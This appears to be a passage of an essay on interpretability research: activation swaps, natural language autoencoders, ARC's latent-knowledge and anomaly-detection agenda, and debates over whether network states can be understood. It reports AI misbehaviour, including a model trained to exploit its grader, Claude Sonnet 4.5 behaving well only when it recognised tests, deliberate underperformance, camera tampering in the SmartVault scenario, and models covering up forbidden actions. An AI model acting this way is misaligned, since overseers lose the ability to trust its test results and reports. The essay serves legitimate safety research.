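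These prompts all named France, so they don't show that the model was using an *unspoken* concept. The spider prompt does show this, and the researchers tried the swap on 50 more questions with an unstated intermediate step. It produced the expected answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They then checked whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activation. For each unspoken concept, they built a direction without using the lens, by averaging activations from different prompts that implied the concept. They split this direction into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it, and ran the swap with each part on 90 questions. In one question, they swapped the unspoken concept China for France.

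| What the researchers swapped | Trials with the expected answer |
| --- | --- |
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

A successful swap is stronger evidence of content than a readable description because the answer comes from the model under study. A description can sound right because its writer is good at guessing what fits. A swap tests whether the model gives the particular answer that the proposed meaning predicts. The answers "Beijing" and "Asia" are different words from "China", so a direction that only made the model more likely to say "China" would not explain the results.

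Swapping the unspoken concept, such as "spider", worked earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" direction contains a little of the answer "8". The swap also avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted alignment maps, because the lens is linear and nobody fitted it to these questions.

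NLAs allow similar interventions. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another test, they told the model that even numbers earned a reward and then asked it for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give more odd numbers than a random change to the activation did. The experiment is fragile and did not seem to work on the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld add that the result doesn't distinguish a belief about rewards from a representation of the instructions, which is the gap Chalmers described between finding a concept and finding the system's attitude towards it.

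A swap can also change one behaviour without changing a closely related one. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The network evidently held other information about the language that the swap didn't change. An auditor who changed the state the model reports on might therefore leave the cause of a harmful behaviour in place.

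### The fluent translator

An agnostic can accept the swaps as evidence about some states and still object to the prose descriptions. A translator trained to write fluent sentences will write them whether or not the state means anything. This objection is strong because Anthropic's verbalizers learned their style from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and a penalty discouraged them from writing any other way. The thought-like style of their descriptions is therefore no evidence that the activations are thoughts.

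One control is to take away the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this for two methods older than NLAs in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On six sets of factual questions, a trained verbalizer that read Llama 3's activations averaged 64%. Llama 3 also averaged 64% when it saw only the original text and the question. With Ministral, the version without activations scored higher, 68% to 61%. So questions like these can't show that a verbalizer learns anything from the activations beyond what is in the text.

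Li and colleagues then trained a model, but not the verbalizer, on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. When they assigned real countries and foods to the people at random, the trained verbalizer was right at most 8% of the time on any kind of question. They also trained a verbalizer on the facts and gave it activations from a model that hadn't been trained on them. It still gave the right answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, but others must have come from what the verbalizer had learned in its own training.

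This problem also affects one of Anthropic's best results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to audit a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without seeing any training data, and the NLA sometimes named the study. But the researchers had made the NLA from a copy of the same model, so the verbalizer may already have contained information about the study. The NLA's output is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the information came from the activation.

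A better control is to change the model and keep the verbalizer the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. NLAs built for the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions. The verbalizer couldn't have copied the word from the models' replies, although it might have guessed it from the hints. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, translated the difference between the activations of such a model and those of its original, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. This second test better answers the simplest form of the objection, because the subtraction should remove much of what the two models share and leave what training on the secret word added.

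Shuffling the activations, as Dingeto's chance level in effect does, is a weaker test. It shows that a description fits its own activation better than it fits others, but a description that captured only the topic would also pass.

The most direct control would be to apply an NLA to an untrained network, but nobody seems to have reported doing this. The verbalizer would have to come from a trained model, since a random network can't write. It might well describe the topic of the text correctly, for the same reason that autoencoders found readable features in random transformers. But if it also described plans or suspicions in a network that had learned nothing, auditors would have to discount such descriptions of trained networks as well.

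Predictions about new situations are the hardest test, and the results are mixed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed the model Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge had to work out from the NLA's description alone whether the mark had misled the model. The judge's results improved early in the NLA's training but then levelled off, and better versions of the NLA didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

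NLA descriptions may have been more successful at revealing knowledge that a model can't normally put into words. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language or the period of a book from these descriptions than from the text, although the verbalizer may have made some of the inferences itself.

Their results also confirm that a description can score well on reconstruction without being useful. With longer training, reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved maths problems. A brief extra phase of training that rewarded true statements made the descriptions more accurate, but applying this reward for too long made them vague.

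### Reasoning traces that belong to another problem

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using mazes because a program can check every step. They trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained the maze, a trace of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path to the goal. In another version of the training data, they swapped the traces so that each maze came with the trace from a different one.

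| Training data | Solved: same kind of maze | Solved: mazes with long corridors | Solved: open caves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct ones. Further training that rewarded only correct paths could also make good traces worse. In one model, it raised the share of mazes solved from 41% to 64% but lowered the share of correct solutions with a valid trace from 89% to 52%.

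This is a real example of what the agnostic has in mind, at least for written steps. These steps helped the models even though they didn't mean what a reader would take them to mean. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling such text "thinking" is dangerous because it misleads people about how the models work.

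But the study doesn't show that written steps are always meaningless. The models trained on swapped traces would not have benefited from making their traces fit the maze. When the traces in the training data were correct, about 98% of the correct solutions to familiar mazes came with a valid trace. There is also evidence that written steps can help a model reach its answer. When Anthropic's researchers removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at maths problems it had to answer immediately. Its performance fell less when it could write out its working, probably because the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

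The maze study examined only what the models wrote, so it leaves the question about activations open. A trace of some other maze doesn't contain the locations of the walls in this one, so when the model writes a correct path, its activations must carry information about the actual maze. They might track the walls and open squares in a way that researchers could read, or they might be as messy as Wolfram's rule arrays. Researchers could test this by replacing those activations with ones from a different maze. If the model then wrote a path through that other maze, its internal states would be about mazes even though its written steps were not.

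## Can a system be checked without knowing what its states mean?

Swapping a maze model's activations would test an interpretation that researchers already had in mind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to check systems without any such interpretation. Its researchers look for explanations of a network that a computer can use even if no person can understand them. ARC thinks nobody can safely assume that people will understand the meanings that matter, though it does not deny that internal states have meanings.

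### The vault and the reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system protects a diamond. The system includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. People judge only the video because many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but keeps the camera showing it would therefore look as good as a plan that stops the thief.

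For the predictor to predict the video correctly after such a plan, its states must carry information about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report that information. The obvious method is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's states and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Researchers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope its answers stay honest in complicated ones.

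The trouble is that two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* uses the predictor's states to work out where the diamond is, while a *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A simple plan stops the thief | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
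| The thief visibly takes the diamond | No | "No" | "No" |
| A complicated plan secretly tampers with the camera | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so it can't distinguish between the reporters. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistake.

Better training data can rule out some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then supplies the correct answers. The camera's software has 100 flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer overlooks. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, would answer every training question correctly and still fail when the AI finds a flaw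 that no person would think of.

This argument is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the labels don't rule out the human simulator, not that training would produce it. But something similar already happens in practice when activation oracles merely paraphrase the nearby text.

### Finding a glider with two sensors

Another approach is to find the reason why the camera normally shows a diamond, and then check whether the same reason applies to a new plan. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through this idea in a much simpler world. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves across the grid:

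| Row | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| 2 | □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| 3 | ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| 4 | □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down.

Suppose some scientists know neither the rules nor what a glider looks like. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, which fire when their cells are alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, we would expect 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps to have A firing and B firing exactly 100 steps later. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider.

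They then train a model to predict the sensors' readings. Suppose that this model happens to work by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the rules of the Game of Life for 1,000 steps. A search for the reason behind the correlation could go like this:

1. Treat all the cells as independent. The share of live cells then falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. This estimate makes A and B unrelated, so it doesn't explain the correlation.
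2. Look for a series of events that would connect the sensors. Five particular cells are all alive at the start with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.001%, and a glider has four shapes, so one starts at any given place with a probability of about 0.004%.
3. Since the grid soon becomes mostly empty, assume that nothing gets in the glider's way. If it is on the right diagonal, it passes A and reaches B after 25 × 4 = 100 steps.

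The estimated frequency is now about 0.004%, which is 40 times the first estimate but still less than half the true figure, partly because gliders can also form later. To find out whether a glider caused a particular pair of readings, a computer only has to check whether, as in the explanation, a glider appeared and nothing stopped it. Nobody needs to have looked at the five cells and understood them.

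The example also answers part of the agnostic's argument from automata. The symbols in Rule 110 are moving patterns too, but an interpreter needs the code to find them, whereas the scientists could pick out the glider as "whatever causes this correlation" before they knew anything else about it. Inside their model, the pattern arguably even has content. It stands for a glider in the world that the sensors observe, and the model is mistaken if it simulates a glider where there isn't one.

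However, ARC chose a model that follows the true rules of its world, which makes the search look easy, and worked through the example only on paper. ARC also describes several unsolved difficulties. One is that some other pattern might occasionally set off both sensors. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation and a pattern called an acorn explains the other 0.01%. ARC proposes setting a threshold, such as 99.9%, and looking for any explanation that reaches it without covering the new case. An explanation that leaves out acorns still reaches the threshold, so the computer would flag an acorn as possibly not a glider. In the vault, real diamonds would explain nearly all the training videos that show a diamond, so the computer would flag a plan that relied on a fake.

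The same test can also flag normal cases. A "glider gun" is a pattern that produces a stream of real gliders, but the explanation above covers only gliders that come from the random starting grid. ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider and not its source, but isn't sure this works. Worse, every new case has some feature that was rare in training. An explanation restricted to cases without that feature would still account for almost all of the training data, so every new case could look suspicious. ARC hopes to exclude explanations that mention a feature without using it.

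This plan is called mechanistic anomaly detection. According to a 2026 overview by one ARC researcher, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while ARC works on finding explanations in the first place.

### Explanations that aren't proofs

The argument about gliders is not a proof, because it treats cells as independent when they aren't. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls arguments of this kind heuristic explanations. The person making one assumes that a system's parts are unrelated until someone points out a structure that connects them, and then revises the estimate. Someone who guesses that a tenth of π's decimal digits are zeros reasons the same way, treating the digits as random because they know of no reason not to.

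ARC doesn't think proofs will work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including interactions that make no difference. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved that a small transformer reaches at least a certain accuracy. Checking every input gave the best guarantee but the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. ARC's heuristic explanation of the same network came much closer to its true accuracy than the guarantees did. But a heuristic explanation can be wrong if it misses a structure.

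ARC measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed both an upper and a lower half, each made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

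| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Once we know that the last gate is an OR, each TRUE carries only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, so 256 of them carry 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. Specifying the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and by itself reduces the surprise by hardly more than that.

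The last pattern shows that the lower half always computes the opposite of the upper half, which explains the rest. In a smaller version, the upper half might be "p AND q" and the lower half "(NOT p) OR (NOT q)", which is true exactly when "p AND q" is false. One half is always true, so an OR of the two is always true.

Like Dennett's test for a real pattern, surprise accounting penalises an explanation for the freedom the interpreter had in choosing it. It also allows for systems with no elegant explanation. If a network has simply memorised some facts, a look-up table may be the best explanation of its behaviour, and it is acceptable under this method when no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

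The calculation doesn't depend on what the eight inputs stand for. They could be about chess, the weather or nothing, and 23 bits would still explain why the circuit always outputs TRUE. It is therefore possible to explain a system's behaviour completely without learning anything about what its states mean.

### Do explanations always exist?

ARC's method works only if there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of π's digits turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to discover why. Eric Neyman presented a precise version of this idea, as a conjecture, in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The essay's forum version dates the conjecture to 2023 and says that ARC's confidence in its whole plan depends partly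 on it.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. C has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

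- For every C with the property P(C), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" means the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice serves as the explanation, and V = 1 means the algorithm accepts it. The second condition matters because an algorithm that accepted everything would meet the first.

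Suppose n is 10, so that the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. In general it is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that for every circuit with the property, there is some short, checkable evidence that the circuit might have it.

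V may make mistakes, as long as it accepts at most 1% of random circuits. If no mistakes were allowed, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this, so allowing some mistakes makes the conjecture much easier to believe.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. Neyman suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics could not prove it even if it is true, because they could not rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting any of those versions would therefore show that the conjecture or the assumption is false.

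Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't follow that internal states have meanings. The conjecture is only that reasons exist. The order in a crystal has a reason, but the crystal's atoms represent nothing. Neyman also points out that the advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way, even if it leads V to accept.

The conjecture is harder to reconcile with Wolfram's comparison of a trained network to a wall of stones that happened to fit. ARC can accept part of the comparison, because its explanations may include facts about which pieces were tried and kept during training. But such an explanation could be enormous, which is why ARC gave up on making its explanations readable by humans.

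### Estimating disasters too rare to see

*Competing with sampling* sets out a more concrete goal that ARC adopted in 2025. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. ARC wants an algorithm that makes this estimate from the network's weights and an explanation of them, at least as accurately as sampling and in no more time.

The aim is to catch behaviour too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a disaster occurs on one input in 10¹⁸, so nobody could run enough tests to see it. If an explanation shows that the disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, a few million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately. Multiplying them gives the probability of the disaster, 10⁻¹⁸.

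ARC's example is easy to understand, but ARC expects that real explanations may be as large as the network and just as unreadable. Such an explanation might simply contain the answer, so ARC requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions.

ARC's algorithm also may not assume that a network's behaviour on unexamined inputs resembles its behaviour on examined ones. Suppose that a network outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs, and that the only explanation available predicts an average of 0. Sampling those inputs would give an estimated average of 1. ARC's algorithm would count those 100 outputs as 1s but keep estimating an average of 0 for the rest, until it had an explanation that supported a different estimate. Refusing to extrapolate from the first 100 inputs is sensible if the network might behave well only when someone is watching.

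The best result so far is in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which estimates the average output of simple layered networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations, and it never ran the network. In practice it was often slower than sampling, because the researchers had not adapted it to the hardware. More importantly, the networks' weights were random, so the networks had learned nothing and there was no structure to explain.

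Trained networks are much harder, even when tiny. *AlgZoo* is ARC's collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. When ARC released the collection, the largest network its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had tried hard to understand one with 432 and failed. Jacob Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% for the best models seems less extreme by this standard of understanding.

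The 2026 overview raises a deeper problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights ended up like that, no analysis of the finished network would work. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each structure as it forms. Nothing suggests that ordinary training scrambles weights so completely, but if it did, the same problem would affect probes and translators that see only the finished network.

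### A former researcher's doubts

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. His main worry is about brute facts, which have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of GPT-2 has to include this as a brute fact. But if explanations may contain brute facts, one of them could be "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which is what an auditor needs explained.

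A search for explanations could also pursue ones that the network doesn't use. Suppose that a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects the two. A theory of gravity would explain both, so the search might use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's laws and never get to the parts of the network that matter for deception.

Matolcsi has a related worry about explanations that appeal to goals. We explain why there is food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. We could similarly explain the SmartVault by saying that a competent system is trying to make the camera show a diamond. This explanation is true whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

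Matolcsi also finds the no-coincidence principle dubious. When he and his colleagues went through famous mathematical statements, they usually found a simple reason to believe each one, but they could not find one for the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about grids of 1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected to be true. He puts the chance that ARC's full plan will work at about 0%, and says his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He still thinks the work might produce something useful along the way.

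By 2026, ARC had changed its plan. Its researchers no longer accept unexplained facts about anything that follows from the computation itself. If losing the queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win, they want an explanation that predicts that number. Only facts about the outside world may go unexplained, and the search should prefer the simplest ones that are sufficient. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. The explanation no longer needs room for minor details, because the algorithm can work them out when a question requires them.

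This is a good reply to the "Obama" example, but it relies on a measure of simplicity that ARC has not tested on real networks. ARC also concedes that it has made the plan more ambitious, since an explanation now has to cover everything a network has learned. ARC agrees, too, that if the AI delegates its job to a second AI, nothing guarantees that the second one will behave well.

### Christiano's bet

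Paul Christiano (2026), who returned to ARC as its executive director that August, says in *Returning to ARC* that success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour was, so that if gradient descent can train a network, it can also find an explanation of what the network does. He gives the second bet less than an even chance.

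He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and few other plans would still work if they did. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce a 20% risk to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

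In the discussion below the essay, Christiano was asked whether such a system could reveal that a chess program was losing on purpose. He replied that the word "trying" would never appear in its output. Instead, the estimated chance of winning would fall, because the explanation would capture whatever made the program lose. An auditor could also ask how likely a thorough investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when an AI system begins to take over.

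It would not jump if the takeover were good enough to deceive the investigators, which is the SmartVault problem again. Christiano accepts this, and says that ARC will eventually have to find a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, as the glider example tries to do, and not only to the observations.

One commenter objected that a network's weights can't determine which differences in its behaviour matter to people, since the same action may be helpful in one situation and manipulative in another. That seems right. ARC may not need to interpret the system's states, but somebody still has to choose what to estimate, and even a perfectly accurate estimate of the wrong quantity could be useless to an auditor.

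## Do those who doubt interpretation give up too early?

Someone who thinks a network's states have discoverable meanings may see ARC's plan to do without human understanding as giving up on a solvable problem. On this view, researchers' failure to read most of what happens inside networks is evidence about their tools and effort, not about whether the meaning is there.

That is right about weak tools but wrong as a general rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a network's states have meanings a person could read, and then a search finds none. If the search had only a 30% chance of finding readable meanings that were there, the person's confidence should fall from 50% to 41%:

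0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

If a search had a 90% chance of finding meanings that exist, its failure should lower confidence that they exist from 50% to 9%. A failed search is therefore stronger evidence when the search was good. Many early searches probably weren't very good, if Cammarata is right that the field misread its evidence about neurons for years.

Whether the charge is fair also depends on why someone stops looking. They might think there is no meaning to find, that the meaning exists but people can't grasp it, or that people could find it but not soon enough to matter.

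The charge of giving up too early is strongest against someone who concludes that an internal state has no meaning. Failed searches with weak tools hardly support that conclusion, and experiments such as swapping "spider" for "ant" count against it for some states. But someone who is meaning-agnostic doesn't claim this and can keep looking for a meaning, just as a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is ill can order another test.

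Someone who thinks the meaning is beyond human understanding may have an argument that doesn't rely on past failures, and the charge of giving up too early doesn't apply to that argument. Someone who stops looking for lack of time may fully agree that the meaning is there.

### A decade of disappointing results

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the doubters' best case against mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by tracing the neurons and circuits responsible for it. They say that this research has repeatedly caused excitement for over a decade, but that no finding has held up over time.

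| Method | What researchers hoped it would show | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature visualisation | What an image network's neuron detects | Many neurons responded to unrelated things, and typical images were hard to make sense of |
| Saliency maps | Which parts of an image led to a decision | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers |
| Finding the sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT | The neuron's theme | The theme vanished when researchers used a different collection of text |
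| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters | Which parts perform a certain task | It took months, and the parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | A network's concepts | They were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages |

This is good evidence that the methods were unreliable, but some of the failures reveal little about the networks. A saliency map that looks much the same after part of the network is randomized would do so whether or not the trained network had readable states. The BERT and Chinchilla results are more worrying because researchers found a pattern, but it held only for some inputs.

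Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. Potts treats scepticism as a call to find better methods, but concedes that interpretability had no real success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, neither noticing the problem nor fixing it required finding a circuit inside the model.

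Smith, Nanda and colleagues describe a better example that came soon afterwards. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The rise might have occurred because the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, but Smith, Nanda and colleagues doubt this.

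The example supports both sides. Researchers learned something important by changing an internal state according to its supposed meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". But they found the direction for this change by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of effort.

Hendrycks and Hiscott don't argue that networks have no meaningful states, either. They say it is only an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific steps a person could grasp. But they want researchers to study patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say carry meaning, and to use those patterns to make models more honest, for example. They compare this to meteorology, which doesn't track every molecule. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternative. Still,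 he and Hiscott advise researchers to keep looking for meaning, but at a higher level.

### Can a paragraph explain a terabyte?

Their argument from size doesn't depend on the record. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that if such an explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who made the similar point in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

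But an explanation doesn't have to be able to replace the thing it explains. A telephone directory may hold a million numbers, but one sentence can explain how to find any of them, because the sentence doesn't have to include the numbers. Much of a language model's size may come from stored facts, which an auditor could look up when needed. The auditor also doesn't have to fit every explanation into one paragraph.

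A more serious problem is that short explanations leave things out. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases where no simple rule works, and that these are often where the danger lies. An explanation could be right about almost everything a model does and still miss the one situation in which the model causes a disaster. This is a good reason not to certify a model as safe just because its main mechanisms look harmless, but it doesn't rule out understanding the unusual cases one at a time once they are found.

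Computational irreducibility sets a similar limit, because it still allows short cuts to some of what a system will do.

### The bet that people can understand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that believers in interpretation have to assume "alien" concepts don't account for most of a network's important computation. A concept is alien if the network relies on it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. A concept that people lack today but could learn with effort isn't alien. If the assumption is false, interpretability may be fundamentally flawed.

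The strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence. The weak form is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field needs some version of the principle, but they offer no argument that it is true and invite others to prove or refute it.

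Some optimists about interpretation hope for something like the theory of universal computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any mind that can explain things well enough can understand any other such mind. The analogy seems weak, because the ability to simulate a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. With enough paper, a person could carry out every multiplication in a neural network by hand and still have no idea what the network was doing.

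The principle also assumes that people have enough time, good explanations, and good tools. If understanding a system would take ten thousand years, the strong form could be true but useless to an auditor. The weak form again has the problem of unusual cases, because the behaviour that people didn't understand might be the dangerous part.

*On optimism for interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a simpler reason for confidence. Researchers have a network's weights and activations, so everything that happens inside it is visible "if we just knew how to look". But, as with an encrypted message, having all the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn to read it, or that what it means can be put in human terms.

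Believing either that people can grasp the meanings or that they can't is a bet. ARC's agenda is one way to avoid betting. A researcher who does bet should still care how long the work will take.

### The race against better models

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers might not have enough time. He thought they were close to a breakthrough, and bet strongly that within 5–10 years they would have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. But he expected AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

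As of December 2026, the bet on 5–10 years is still open, because the period doesn't end until 2035. The 2027 goal looks doubtful. Anthropic now bases monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its researchers say that these aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so Anthropic's list of over 30 million features covered at most about 3% of them.

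Amodei was right to worry about speed. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in realistic conditions, and he thought interpretability was the most likely way to get it. By the end of 2026, models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People could tell from the models' behavior that something had gone wrong, and interpretability researchers then helped work out why.

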